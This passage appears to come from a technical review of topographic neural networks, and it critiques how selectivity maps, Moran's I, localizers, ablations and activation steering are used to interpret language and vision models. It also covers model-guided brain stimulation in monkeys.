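A map can mislead most when its patches are weakly selective. If every unit in a patch has a d′ of 0.5 for faces, responses are normally distributed and half the images show faces, the best guess from one unit about whether an image shows a face is right about 60% of the time. With 100 such units whose responses vary independently within each category, the average has a d′ of 5 and the guess is right more than 99% of the time. But if the units' responses correlate at 0.8 within each category, as those of neighbours on a smooth sheet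 might, the average has a d′ of only 0.56 and the guess is right 61% of the time. A large patch may therefore provide little more information about faces than one of its units, even though its size makes it look like strong evidence.

The units in a patch with a low d′ respond somewhat more to faces on average, if the difference holds up on new images. That isn't enough to show that the patch is a face detector, or that an alarm connected to its average activity would catch most faces. The patch may still carry a lot of information about faces, because later layers can use small differences between its units. Truong and Hasson's networks, for example, classified 100 categories from deviations around a strong common signal. A selectivity map would not show such a code because it colours each unit separately.

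## Finding linguistic and cognitive functions on the map

It is harder to tell what a patch represents on a language model's sheet than on an image network's. Two sets of sentences usually differ in several ways at once, such as vocabulary, grammar, and how predictable the next word is. A patch that responds more strongly to one set could be responding to any of these differences, so its label depends heavily on how well the experimenter has matched the two sets.

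### A language network in TopoLM

Rathi and colleagues looked for a language network in TopoLM using the standard contrast between sentences and nonwords, with a threshold of p < 0.05 after correction. They grew each cluster until no neighbouring unit passed the threshold, so each cluster is a connected group of units that all passed.

The size of the clusters therefore depends on how many units pass, and units pass easily here. With 160 items on each side, t is about nine times d′, so even a unit with a d′ of 0.3 has a t-value of 2.7. If diagonal neighbours count as touching, a large sheet with its units in random order forms clusters that stretch from edge to edge once about 41% of the units pass. A few large clusters are weak evidence of order unless the control has no large clusters.

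To find out what the clusters respond to, Rathi and colleagues tested them with new stimuli of four kinds: sentences, scrambled words, scrambled nonwords, and "Jabberwocky" sentences, which have normal grammar but invented content words. Human language areas respond most to sentences, less to scrambled words and Jabberwocky, and least to nonwords. TopoLM's clusters had similar response profiles and responded more to sentences than to Jabberwocky or nonwords, but they did not respond more to sentences than to scrambled words.

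The control didn't reproduce the human pattern either, so Rathi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the transformer rather than to topography. Calling these units a "language network" overstates what they do, because they seem to need real words, whether or not the words form a sentence. Someone inspecting the model couldn't have learned this from the map alone and would have needed the further set of stimuli.

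### Verbs, nouns and the effect of smoothing

To test a finer distinction, between verbs and nouns, Rathi and colleagues used 288 pairs of verbs and 288 pairs of nouns from a brain-imaging study by Hauptman and colleagues. They coloured each unit by whether it preferred verbs or nouns and computed Moran's I for the map. They also used 160 single words from a study by Moseley and Pulvermüller, 40 each of concrete nouns (such as "goose"), concrete verbs ("knit"), abstract nouns ("clue") and abstract verbs ("dwell"). The table gives the results for TopoLM, its control, and Topoformer-BERT, the larger of the two Topoformer models.

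| Moran's I for verbs against nouns | TopoLM | Control | Topoformer-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Word pairs, after smoothing | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Concrete words | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Abstract words | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.61 |

In the word pairs, "to" came before every verb and "the" before every noun, so a unit that only detected "the" would have counted as noun-selective. Rathi and colleagues repeated the test without these words and the clusters became more distinct, which shows that they do not depend only on "to" and "the".

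The second row needs more caution. To imitate fMRI, Rathi and colleagues smoothed the model's activations over the sheet before computing selectivity. Their bell-shaped filter, two units wide at half its height, replaces each unit's activation with a weighted average in which a unit at distance $d$ has weight $2^{-d^2}$. The unit itself counts as 1, the units directly beside it as ½, and its diagonal neighbours as ¼.

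For independent values of equal variance, this makes the correlation between two smoothed units about

$$2^{-d^2/2},$$

which is 0.71 for units side by side and 0.50 for diagonal neighbours. Each unit has four neighbours of each kind, so a completely random map should have a Moran's I of about 0.60 after smoothing. That is exactly the control's score. Smoothing alone makes an unordered model look clustered, and the fair comparison is the one before smoothing, 0.48 against 0.11.

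The human map, an average over 22 people with 32,492 points on the cortical surface, had a Moran's I of 0.96. Averaging and scanning both blur the map, so we can't infer from this value whether individual neurons are more tightly clustered than TopoLM's units.

Even the 0.48 doesn't show that the distinction between verbs and nouns is special in TopoLM's layout, because a meaningless contrast also tends to give a smooth map on a topographic sheet. The right baseline is the value for random splits of the same words.

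The difference between concrete and abstract words is more informative, because the same units in the same positions gave 0.80 for concrete words and 0.23 for abstract ones. Moseley and Pulvermüller had found a similar difference in people. Brain areas distinguished concrete verbs from concrete nouns, but they found no evidence of this for abstract words. TopoLM's "verb" patches may respond to physical actions rather than to a part of speech. Ambiguous words could also explain the difference. "Guide" is on the list of abstract nouns, but it is also a common verb, and without context a model has no information about which is meant.

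### Smooth maps with no selective units

Topoformer-BERT has a higher Moran's I than TopoLM for the word pairs, although only 10.61% of its units distinguish verbs from nouns significantly, and none do for the single words. Its Moran's I is nearly identical for concrete and abstract words, at 0.60 and 0.61, which suggests that the measure barely reflects the difference between verbs and nouns. Topoformer's local wiring makes neighbouring units respond alike to everything, including chance differences between two lists of words.

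Moran's I cannot detect this problem, because multiplying every value on a map by the same number leaves the statistic unchanged. A sheet whose units all have t-values between −0.1 and 0.1 can score as high as one whose t-values run from −10 to 10. A smooth map is therefore not necessarily meaningful, and papers that report Moran's I should also report how selective the units are.

Rathi and colleagues tried to combine the two in a variant called *island Moran's I*. They found each connected group of significant units, computed Moran's I within it, and averaged over the groups regardless of size. For the word pairs, TopoLM scored 0.52 before smoothing and Topoformer-BERT −0.51.

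A negative score sounds as if the neighbours in Topoformer-BERT have opposite preferences, but it could simply mean that the islands are tiny. When all $n$ units of an island touch one another, the formula gives

$$I=-\frac{1}{n-1}$$

whatever their values. An island of two units always scores −1, an island of three in an L-shape always scores −0.5, and a two-by-two square always scores −0.33. The variant therefore measures the size of the islands as well as the order inside them.

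The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Topoformer-BERT, as Rathi and colleagues partly acknowledge. It learned from less text than TopoLM, and it has maps only in its attention layers, which have little context to process when the stimulus is one or two words. Topoformer-BERT does have clusters of selective units when whole sentences are contrasted with nonwords. And with only 40 words in each category, a unit with a d′ of 0.5 has a t-value of 2.2, which would rarely remain significant after correction for hundreds of tests.

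### Meaning and grammar in Topoformer

In *Topoformer*, BinHuraib and colleagues test Topoformer-BERT on eight sets of 76 sentences, each set split evenly between two kinds. One set compares intact sentences with scrambled ones. Three compare broad kinds of meaning: living against non-living things, concrete against abstract, and visual against motor. The researchers used ChatGPT to write most of the sentences for these three from lists of words, and checked that the two halves of each set were about equally predictable.

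In the remaining four sets, the sentences come in nearly identical pairs. One set pairs plausible statements with implausible ones, for example that a sunflower has yellow petals and that a peanut does. The other three concern grammar, including agreement between subject and verb ("The authors that hurt the senator are good" versus "is good").

The maps for the last layer's keys show strong selectivity for the broad kinds of meaning and weak selectivity for grammar. The difference is larger than it looks, because the two groups of maps use different colour scales. The strongest colour stands for $p=10^{-10}$ in the maps for meaning and intactness, and for $p=0.01$ in the maps for the paired sentences. About one unit in a hundred reaches $p=0.01$ by chance, and on a smooth sheet such units lie together in patches.

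The network may have units for grammar even though the measured selectivity was weak. BinHuraib and colleagues averaged each unit's activity over all the words of a sentence. If a unit responds only to a wrong verb, averaging over an eight-word sentence divides that response by eight. The broad contrasts don't have this problem, since most words differ between a sentence about a gnu and one about an oven.

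They also trained a classifier to tell the two halves of each set apart from the pattern of activity. They reduced the activity to 50 components, trained on 80% of the sentences, and tested on the remaining 15 or so. For reflexive pronouns ("hurt themselves" against "hurt himself"), the classifier was right only about 18% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. BinHuraib and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The result is probably *below* chance because the sentences come in nearly identical pairs. If one member of a pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a classifier that has memorised the first will give the second the same label, which is always wrong. A fair test would keep both members of a pair in the same set.

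The non-topographic control reached similar accuracies, so it holds about as much of this information without a map. BinHuraib and colleagues also compared Topoformer-BERT with brain scans of five people reading 1,000 sentences. The main patterns of variation in the model matched those in the brain, and the control's patterns matched about as well.

The average activity of the units was also nearly the same for living and non-living things, both in Topoformer-BERT and in two ordinary models, and no region becomes active specifically for animals. The coloured patches show small deviations from a common pattern, similar to those that encoded the categories in Truong and Hasson's image classifiers. BinHuraib and colleagues still think the maps help with interpretation, but they write that the problem is "far from solved" and that the main dimensions of their map are not easy to interpret.

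### How much context a unit uses

Another way to map a language model is to measure how far back in the text each unit's response depends on earlier words. Neuroscientists have found that parts of the human language system differ in this respect, and Deb and colleagues report the same kind of organisation in their language TopoNets. They used a word-swapping method by Skrill and Norman-Haignere on GPT-Neo-125M. It replaces words at different distances and records how much each unit's response changes. For a distance $\Delta$, they describe the effect as

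$$\theta(\Delta)\approx c(\Delta+1)^{-a}+(1-c)e^{-b\Delta}.$$

The effect is 1 at distance zero and declines with distance. The constants $a$ and $b$ set how fast the two parts decline, and $c$ sets the weight of each part. With $a=b=1$, a unit with $c=1$ has a tenth of its original sensitivity at a distance of nine, while a unit with $c=0$ has about a ten-thousandth.

This avoids having to match two sets of sentences, because the same procedure gives every unit a value. But the value measures only how much text a unit uses, not what it uses the text for. A unit that tracks the topic of an article might have the same window as one that tracks whether a bracket is still open.

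TopoLoss should also produce clusters of units with similar windows. Neighbours with nearly the same weights respond alike to any input, including texts with swapped words, so they will have similar windows even if context length plays no special role in the network.

### Topo-Omni's regions

Topo-Omni has all its sensory and linguistic layers on one sheet, so AlKhamissi and colleagues could look for a much wider range of functions. Most of their localizers come from a set by Marvi and colleagues that neuroscientists use to find many brain regions in a single short session. It combines videos of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and words with recordings of stories, nonwords, arithmetic and "quilted" speech, which is cut up and reassembled to be unintelligible. For the visual and speech regions, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the model's responses to the set's ten conditions with those of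 six people.

The three cognitive contrasts use written text, which goes straight to the language module:

- The language contrast compares sentences with nonwords.
- The reasoning contrast compares arithmetic problems with questions about stories. In people, it picks out the multiple-demand network, which is active during many kinds of difficult task.
- The theory-of-mind contrast compares questions about a person's false belief with questions about an outdated photograph. Both require the reader to keep track of information that is no longer true, but only the first is about somebody's mind.

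The fourth column below gives how often a guess based on a single measurement with that d′ could be correct, assuming two equally common categories and normally distributed responses. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Region | Units | d′ | Correct guesses | Correlation with human profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 339 | 0.36 | 57% | 0.88 |
| Scenes | 353 | 0.21 | 54% | 0.63 (not significant) |
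| Bodies | 309 | 0.21 | 54% | 0.38 (not significant) |
| Written words | 261 | 0.19 | 54% | 0.61 (not significant) |
| Objects | 301 | 0.14 | 53% | 0.89 |
| Speech | 340 | 0.19 | 54% | 0.69 |
| Language | 622 | 1.39 | 76% | – |
| Reasoning | 586 | 0.54 | 61% | – |
| Theory of mind | 598 | 0.15 | 53% | – |

AlKhamissi and colleagues give an average correlation of 0.75 for the visual regions, but this leaves out bodies. With bodies included, it is 0.68.

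The d′ values are low except for language, and they seem to be higher when the two sets of stimuli differ more. Sentences and nonwords have almost nothing in common. Arithmetic problems differ from stories both in difficulty and in containing numbers, so some of the "reasoning" units may be number detectors. The stories about beliefs and those about photographs are well matched, and their d′ is only 0.15. A high d′ may therefore reflect poorly matched stimuli more than a specialised region.

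Some of these preferences are weaker than the significance tests suggest. For theory of mind, AlKhamissi and colleagues report a t-value of 25.4, but this test treats the 598 units as independent observations, even though the spatial loss trains neighbouring units to respond alike. When they instead tested each unit across the stimuli, no unit passed p < 0.001 after correction, so they relaxed the threshold to 0.05 for this contrast only.

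Topo-Omni also has units that prefer human voices to other sounds such as water, vehicles and musical instruments. The test sounds came from a study by Pernet and colleagues with 218 listeners. In another test, units in the audio encoder that preferred similar pitches tended to be close together, but the sheet has no single gradient from low to high pitch like the one in human auditory cortex. The vision encoder has smooth maps of position in the visual field but no clear pinwheels.

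The audio encoder doesn't respond to visual categories, and the vision encoder doesn't respond to speech. AlKhamissi and colleagues count this as brain-like, but the architecture guarantees it, because neither encoder receives the other's input. The language module receives both kinds of input, and the visual localizers also find selective regions there unless a rule restricts the search to the vision encoder. An engineer who wanted to find every face-selective unit in the model would have to search both the vision encoder and the language module.

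### The same units in the control

AlKhamissi and colleagues ran the same localizers on Topo-Omni's non-topographic control. The control had about as many selective units as Topo-Omni, and they were about as selective. But they were scattered over the sheet, whereas Topo-Omni's formed large patches.

The control's units also match human response profiles about as well as Topo-Omni's do. AlKhamissi and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.51 for Topo-Omni and 0.49 for the control across six visual and speech regions. Topo-Omni was closer to the human profile for faces, scenes and objects, and the control was closer for written words, bodies and speech. They conclude that the spatial loss rearranges these responses over the sheet without changing the underlying tuning.

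Topo-Omni had a higher island Moran's I than the control for every contrast. The control isn't expected to have clusters, and the few it has for voices arise mainly from smoothing. The smoothing filter was four units wide, wider than for TopoLM, and by the same reasoning as before it would give a sheet of random values a Moran's I of about 0.88. The maps in the paper's main figures used a filter eight units wide, which would give about 0.97 if the units are again one millimetre apart. The unsmoothed selectivity values would be a better guide for an engineer.

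Topo-Omni's lead is large for vision and hearing but much smaller for language, reasoning and theory of mind. AlKhamissi and colleagues think this is because Topo-Omni formed its sheet while processing videos with sound, whereas the cognitive localizers consist of text. This makes sense because the spatial loss compares units only on the inputs that the network receives in training. Two units may respond alike to 4,000 videos but differently to a page of arithmetic. If the explanation is right, anyone inspecting a map can expect it to be least orderly for inputs unlike those used to form it.

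Linguistic and cognitive features therefore seem about as easy to find in an ordinary network as in a topographic one, provided someone already has a localizer. Topo-Omni's control has similar populations of selective units, and Topoformer's control allows similar decoding. The topographic networks give clearer pictures, which may help people notice how the features relate to one another, but nobody has shown that localizers pick out better units in them.

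### How coarse the tested features are

Most of these contrasts are very broad. An engineer could tell sentences from nonwords, or living from non-living things, by looking at the input. The contrast between verbs and nouns is somewhat finer, and the finest tests, on agreement and reflexive pronouns, gave the weakest maps. Someone inspecting a language model usually wants to find something much narrower, such as a particular topic, a fact, or the model's tendency to flatter its user.

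Narrow features should form patches less readily, because a response-based loss depends on correlations over many inputs, and a rare feature hardly affects these. Suppose two units are unrelated except that both jump by five standard deviations whenever a certain topic comes up, which happens in one input out of 10,000. Their correlation is then only about 0.0025, so the spatial loss does almost nothing to place the topic's units side by side, even though they respond to it strongly.

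Space on the sheet is another limit. A TopoLM sheet has 784 units and a cluster has at least ten, so there is room for at most 78 separate patches. For a network in superposition to have a patch for every feature, the patches must overlap, with the same units belonging to a verb patch, a concreteness patch and many others. A map coloured for one contrast at a time hides this overlap and makes each patch look as if it had only one function.

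## Ablating and driving regions

Ablation can check whether a patch's label is accurate. If a patch labelled "faces" also helps the network recognise clocks and plates, a map coloured for faces won't show it, but silencing the patch and testing the network on all three might. An engineer who wanted to remove an unwanted ability would also use ablation, with the map showing which patch to silence.

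### What a selective ablation has to show

A selective ablation removes the target ability and spares the others. One number for how well it does so is the gap

$$G=\Delta_{\text{target}}-\Delta_{\text{others}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{target}}$ is the drop in accuracy on the target and $\Delta_{\text{others}}$ is the average drop on everything else. A large gap shows that the units are specialised, but the map may have nothing to do with it. To credit the map, the gap has to be larger than in the control for the same number of silenced units, as in this invented example:

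| | Topographic network | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, before and after | 90% → 10% | 90% → 20% |
| Other categories, before and after | 90% → 85% | 90% → 80% |
| Gap | 75 points | 60 points |

The map would deserve credit for at most 15 points. Without the second column, a reader might credit it with all 75.

Silencing the same number of units in a topographic and a non-topographic network isn't always a fair comparison. A spatial loss makes neighbouring units redundant, so silencing 50 face units in the topographic network may do little if another 50 near-copies remain. A better method is to silence more and more units in each network until both have lost the same share of their ability to recognise faces, then compare the damage to their other abilities.

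If silencing face units harms only face recognition, this may be because faces are the hardest category, which any damage would affect first. Silencing scene units rules this out if it harms scene recognition and spares face recognition. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. But according to *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, single-site lesion experiments may be insufficient or biased evidence of causation, even when combined into a double dissociation. Redundancy is one possible reason. If either of two groups of units can do a job alone, silencing one has no effect, even though both normally take part.

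### Suppressing the face units in Topo-Omni

AlKhamissi and colleagues intervened on the visual regions of Topo-Omni. Although they call this suppression, they did not set units to zero. For each category $c$ they computed the vector

$$v_c=\bar{a}_{c}-\bar{a}_{\text{others}},$$

the chosen units' average activity for that category minus their average activity for all the other categories. They then added $\lambda v_c$ to the units' activity while the model processed new stimuli. A positive $\lambda$ drives the units towards the category, and a negative one suppresses it. They adapted this from contrastive activation addition, a method that Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024 for steering ordinary language models.

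Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in the vision encoder reduced the model's accuracy at naming the right category for faces to nearly zero, but left its accuracy for bodies, scenes and objects largely intact. Suppressing the units for bodies, scenes or objects instead had little effect on how well the model recognised faces.

This is most of a double dissociation, but for the body, scene and object units, AlKhamissi and colleagues report only the effect on face recognition. If suppressing the body units hardly affects the recognition of bodies, we would expect it to have little effect on the recognition of faces too.

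The sparing of other categories is also weaker evidence than it would be if they had silenced the units. Suppose a later layer scores each category $k$ by a weighted sum of the units' activity, $u_k\cdot a(x)$. After the intervention the score is

$$u_k\cdot a(x)+\lambda\,u_k\cdot v_c,$$

and the second term is the same for every picture $x$. Take a unit with a mean activity of 1.2 for faces and 1.0 for everything else, so that its entry in $v_c$ is 0.2. With $\lambda=-1$, an average face now produces 1.0, like an average picture of something else. A beach that produced 0.7 now produces 0.5, and a street that produced 1.1 now produces 0.9. The beach and the street still differ by 0.4, so if this unit also helps the model tell scenes apart, it can go on doing so. Setting the unit to zero would erase that difference.

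This is only approximately true of Topo-Omni, whose later layers aren't linear, but it means the experiment mainly tests a *direction* in the units' activity. The experiment shows that moving the units along the face direction affects the answer "face" far more than other answers, but not that the units do nothing else. An engineer who only wants to remove an ability may well prefer subtraction to silencing, since it should disrupt other abilities less.

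The near-zero score can be read in a similar way. If the model had to choose among four categories and had only lost its information about faces, it would still score about 25% by guessing. A score near zero suggests that the intervention consistently pushed the model towards other answers, or that the model has a default answer when it finds no face.

### Driving the face units

To drive a category, AlKhamissi and colleagues added the vector to 5% to 30% of the units selective for it. When they drove 15% of the face-selective units, the model reported a face for nearly every stimulus. Driving the body, scene and object units had similar but much weaker effects.

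They conclude that the face units are sufficient for perceiving a face. A more modest claim is that the units are at least sufficient for producing the answer "face". A model that calls a house a face might represent something with eyes and a mouth, or it might only have a strong bias towards that word. Asking the model to describe the face, or to say whether it looks happy, would help distinguish between these explanations.

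Some of the difference between categories may come from the size of the push. Each unit's entry in $v_c$ is the difference between its mean responses, which equals its d′ multiplied by its standard deviation. If the driven units have about the same average d′ as their regions, then relative to its normal variation, each face unit was pushed about 1.7 times as hard as each body or scene unit and 2.6 times as hard as each object unit. Scaling the vectors to the same relative size would show whether face units have more influence for the same push.

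Units with a d′ of 0.36 are weakly selective, so their activity is a poor guide to what any single picture shows. They can still control the model's answer because the intervention shifts many of them in a coordinated way. For example, if 50 units vary independently and a later layer adds them up, shifting each by 0.36 standard deviations shifts the sum by $0.36\sqrt{50}$, or about 2.5 of its own standard deviations. The sheet also covers all 32 layers of the vision encoder, and the residual stream carries each change forward, so shifts in several layers can add up.

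### No intervention on the control

AlKhamissi and colleagues silenced the units that ranked highest in selectivity, rather than every unit within an outlined region of the sheet. Their vector doesn't need positions either, so the same procedure would work on the control, whose selective units are scattered.

They nevertheless credit the map with making the intervention clean, because each category's selective units lie in a compact patch and can be targeted without involving units that belong to other categories. But whether two categories share units depends on what the units respond to, not on where they sit on the sheet. Topo-Omni's body region is compact but responds to faces about as strongly as to bodies.

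AlKhamissi and colleagues report no suppression or driving of the control. Since it has about as many selective units, of similar strength, one would expect suppression to work about as well there. Their experiments are thus good evidence that Topo-Omni's face units affect its answers, and no evidence that topography made them easier to target. (Ranka and colleagues do compare a topographic network with a control, by activation patching.)

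The interventions also cover only visual categories. The only evidence for Topo-Omni's language, reasoning and theory of mind regions is their selectivity, and research on ordinary models gives reason for caution about two of them.

### Selective ablation in networks without a map

Image networks provided early evidence that units can specialise without a topographic map. In 2022, Dobs and colleagues trained ordinary convolutional networks on both faces and objects, and the networks split into two subnetworks, one for each task, according to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They also trained separate networks with the same architecture on faces alone and on objects alone, and *A tale of two lexica* reports that each did worse at the other's task. If the two tasks need different features, training on both would favour some separate units, wherever they are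 in the layer.

*The LLM Language Network* (2024) had already used localizers to find units in language models that matter for language. The same researchers also tried localizers for mathematics and theory of mind, with preliminary results that later work describes as mixed.

The most thorough test is from August 2026. Han and colleagues, in the paper on modular architecture, examined six ordinary language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains. They built each task from pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron in the MLP layers, they estimated how much its activity contributes to the answer:

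$$A_i=\bigl(a_i^{\text{alt}}-a_i^{\text{orig}}\bigr)\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial a_i}.$$

Here $a_i^{\text{orig}}$ and $a_i^{\text{alt}}$ are the neuron's activity on the two versions, and $D$ is the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative. This method, *attribution patching*, approximates activation patching for all neurons at once.

Estimating a neuron's effect by multiplying its change in activity by its gradient can rank neurons quite differently from a localizer. Suppose one neuron's activity falls from 2.0 to 0.5 between the two versions and its gradient is 0.4, so its estimated effect is −0.6. A second neuron's activity falls from 5.0 to 1.0, but its gradient is only 0.01, so its estimated effect is −0.04. If both are equally noisy, a localizer would favour the second neuron, although the rest of the network hardly uses it.

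For each task, Han and colleagues then replaced the activity of that task's top 0.1% of neurons with the values from the alternative problem and tested the model on each of the other 45 tasks.

| Neurons ablated | Accuracy drop on tasks in the same domain | Accuracy drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
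| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Average over all pairs of tasks | 25.9% | 2.5% |

Replacing activity in this way is harsher than removing it, because the new values are evidence for the wrong answer. But Han and colleagues found similar results when they set the neurons to zero or to their average activity. In the models' output, ablating language neurons produced grammatical errors in otherwise sound reasoning, while ablating physical-reasoning neurons produced wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

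These ablations are selective even though they used no map. The neurons for the four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, and the models have no spatial order within a layer. To show that its map helps, a topographic language model would need ablations that are more selective than both these and those in its own control.

TopoLM may be too small for such a test. Han and colleagues found only the broad division between language and everything else in GPT-2, which couldn't solve the reasoning tasks. TopoLM is a model of the same generation, so a failure to find separate reasoning regions in it would be weak evidence about topography.

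The results for localizers are less encouraging. Jamaa and colleagues tested 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They selected theory-of-mind units by comparing ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs, and mathematics units by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. They set the top 1% of units to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing 15 random selections of units and the *least* activated 1%.

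Silencing the top units did not cause a significantly larger drop than both comparisons on any of the six benchmarks. On the MATH problem set, silencing the least activated units did significantly more damage than silencing the most activated ones. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, silencing the mathematics units did more damage than silencing the theory-of-mind units.

The small number of stories is probably part of the problem. With ten on each side, a unit's measured d′ has a standard error of about 0.45. If no unit had any real preference, the top 1% would still have a measured d′ above roughly 1.04. A unit with a true d′ of 0.15, the average in Topo-Omni's theory-of-mind region, would pass that cutoff about 2.3% of the time, compared with 1% for a unit with no preference. So the top 1% could be mostly units that passed the cutoff by chance.

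The least activated units may also be a poor comparison. Jamaa and colleagues took units from the outputs of transformer blocks, where activity can be negative and a large negative value can carry as much information as a large positive one. If the lowest-ranked units include many with large negative values, silencing them removes a lot of information.

Neither explanation helps much with Topo-Omni, which has the same kind of unit on its sheet and uses similar contrasts for reasoning and theory of mind. Until someone ablates those regions, their labels describe only what the units respond to.

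In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), ablating key neurons in Llama-3 changed the part-of-speech tag in 46.3% of cases for verbs, 22.3% for nouns, 59.2% for adjectives and 37% for adverbs. Ablating random neurons changed it in fewer than 5% of cases for all four. This shows that the key neurons matter, but not whether ablating the verb neurons also affects nouns.

### Lesioning parts of a sheet

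Lu and colleagues used a map to choose which part of All-TNN to silence. They silenced either the quarter of the sheet where preferred edge angles varied most or the quarter where they varied least. They also ran the test without the spatial loss, a control that the Topo-Omni experiment lacks. The table gives the accuracy from their 2025 paper at every strength of the loss.

| | Before | Varied quarter silenced | Uniform quarter silenced |
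|---|---|---|---|
| No spatial loss | 37.0% | 32.1% | 25.7% |
| α = 1 | 34.5% | 21.1% | 30.5% |
| α = 10 | 35.9% | 10.2% | 29.1% |
| α = 100 | 35.7% | 10.1% | 24.5% |

Silencing the varied regions does more harm than silencing the uniform ones at all three strengths of the spatial loss. Lu and colleagues conclude that smoothness is a reliable guide to which units one can safely lesion, but "safely" is too strong at $\alpha=100$, where silencing the uniform quarter lowers accuracy by 11 points, almost a third of the network's total, compared with 4 points at $\alpha=1$. A stronger spatial loss makes the uniform regions more alike, but the network also depends on them more.

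Part of the effect may come from where objects appear in the photographs, since the varied regions are in the middle of the sheet, which processes the middle of the image. Removing the middle of the sheet might harm any network with local wiring. In the control, variety is almost constant over the sheet, so choosing regions by variety may not select the middle. Silencing the same positions in both networks would separate the two explanations. Shifting the training images moved both the varied region and the damage, but it also moved the objects, so it doesn't separate them.

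The experiment also measures only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show that an engineer can remove a network's ability to recognize faces while keeping its ability to recognize scenes. It does show that a map can indicate how much an area matters, which is useful for deciding what to remove.

### Stimulating a monkey's visual cortex

An electrode's current reaches whatever lies nearby, so a model that predicts its effect has to represent which neurons are neighbours.

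In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer and colleagues used TDANN-type topographic networks to guide brain stimulation. They eventually want to help blind people see objects by stimulating higher visual areas. Existing implants in early visual cortex can produce simple shapes and letters because positions there correspond to positions in the visual field. Higher areas have no such simple correspondence to guide stimulation.

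They worked with two macaques that had grids of electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex, an area that responds to complex objects. Having matched a position on the model's sheet to each electrode, they simulated a current by changing the activity of a unit at distance $d$ from the electrode by

$$\Delta r(d)=\min\bigl(r_{\text{base}}+\gamma f,\;r_{\max}\bigr)\,e^{-d/\lambda(I)}.$$

The first factor grows with the pulse frequency $f$, at a rate set by $\gamma$, from a baseline $r_{\text{base}}$ of 30 spikes per second to a limit $r_{\max}$ of 200. The second factor decreases with distance from the electrode, and $\lambda(I)$ (not the $\lambda$ of Topo-Omni's interventions) is larger for stronger currents. If the first factor is at its limit and $\lambda(I)$ is 1 mm, the change is 200 spikes per second at the electrode, 74 at 1 mm, 27 at 2 mm and 10 at 3 mm.

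In this formula, the current's effect on a unit depends on the unit's position, not its tuning. On a shuffled sheet, the simulated current would therefore reach a different set of units. A TDANN sheet of 70 by 70 mm with 25,088 units has about 64 units within 2 mm of an electrode. Suppose each receives an equal push. If all of them favour faces, the pushes add up to 64 units' worth. If each is equally likely to favour or oppose faces, the pushes mostly cancel, typically leaving about 8 units' worth. Stimulating a scattered network would therefore have weak and erratic effects on behaviour, while stimulating a clustered one can push behaviour in a definite direction.

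Mehrer and colleagues generated sequences of seven images that gradually changed the activity at a chosen electrode. A monkey saw one of these images for a fifth of a second and then had to look at whichever of the sequence's two end images resembled it more. On half the trials, the researchers sent a current of 50 microamperes through the electrode around the time the first image appeared. They measured whether the current shifted the monkey's choices towards one end of the sequence. Before the experiments, they had used the model to select the electrodes and sequences that should produce the largest shifts.

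In the first experiment, the predicted shifts correlated with the real ones, at 0.58 in one monkey and 0.53 in the other, but the choices did not shift significantly in the intended direction overall. The second experiment had more candidate electrodes but used only one monkey, because signal quality had declined in the other. This time the choices did shift significantly (p = 0.043), but the correlation between predicted and real shifts was only 0.09.

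The abstract presents both successes together, but neither experiment achieved both, as Mehrer and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion. The correlation of 0.09 is only weak negative evidence. Judging by its p-value of 0.8, it comes from about ten combinations of electrode and sequence, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, which includes the correlations from the first experiment. The lack of data also makes the positive results uncertain.

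Mehrer and colleagues also did not compare the model's choices with randomly chosen electrodes and images, which they list as a next step. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the shift in the second experiment would also have occurred at electrodes the model didn't recommend. One could test the role of topography by shuffling the units around each simulated electrode while keeping the model and its chosen electrodes the same. If the predictions stayed as accurate, the map would not be responsible for them.

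They also simulated currents in face-selective parts of the model and turned the resulting activity back into pictures. In one picture, a cat's tail became a second face, and in another, a bear's face grew larger. Similarly, a patient reported seeing faces on top of other objects when doctors stimulated a face-selective region of his brain. But the striking pictures came from a simulated current of 1,000 microamperes, 20 times the current in the monkey experiments, and they are examples that don't show how often such changes occur.

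### What a patch could add in software

An engineer can silence any set of units in software, so a contiguous target is useful only if it is easier to find or if silencing it does less damage to other functions.

Finding the units that support a known ability takes about as much work in a topographic network as in an ordinary one, because a localizer has to measure every unit before anyone can map the responses.

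Ablating a contiguous region may isolate a function more cleanly than ablating the same number of top-scoring units chosen individually, but the region can't score higher on the localizer's own measure. For example, six neighbouring units might have t-values for faces of 9, 8, 2, 9, 1 and 8. The four highest values are 9, 9, 8 and 8, but any four units in a row include at least one with a value of 2 or less. Ablating the region works better only if the localizer is wrong about that unit, which may help with faces in a way the test pictures didn't reveal. This is a reasonable guess on a topographic sheet, because training made neighbours respond alike to many other inputs.

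Redundancy is a second reason to look at neighbours. Suppose 16 near-identical units each contribute 1 to a sum, and a later layer detects a face when the sum is above 6. Silencing eight units leaves a sum of 8 and has no effect, so an engineer who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the units don't matter. Silencing ten leaves 6, and the layer no longer detects the face. In a topographic network, the backups are likely to be next to the units already silenced, so widening the outline should reach them. In an ordinary network, the engineer would have to look for units whose responses correlate with those of the silenced ones. These correlations are easy to compute, but an engineer who didn't suspect there were backups would have no reason to check them.

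A region's neighbours also help predict the side effects of ablating it. Face patches lie close to body patches on TDANN's sheet, and a spatial loss favours gradual changes in what units respond to, so units at the edge of a face patch may contribute to recognising both. An engineer who silences the patch should test for side effects on body recognition first.

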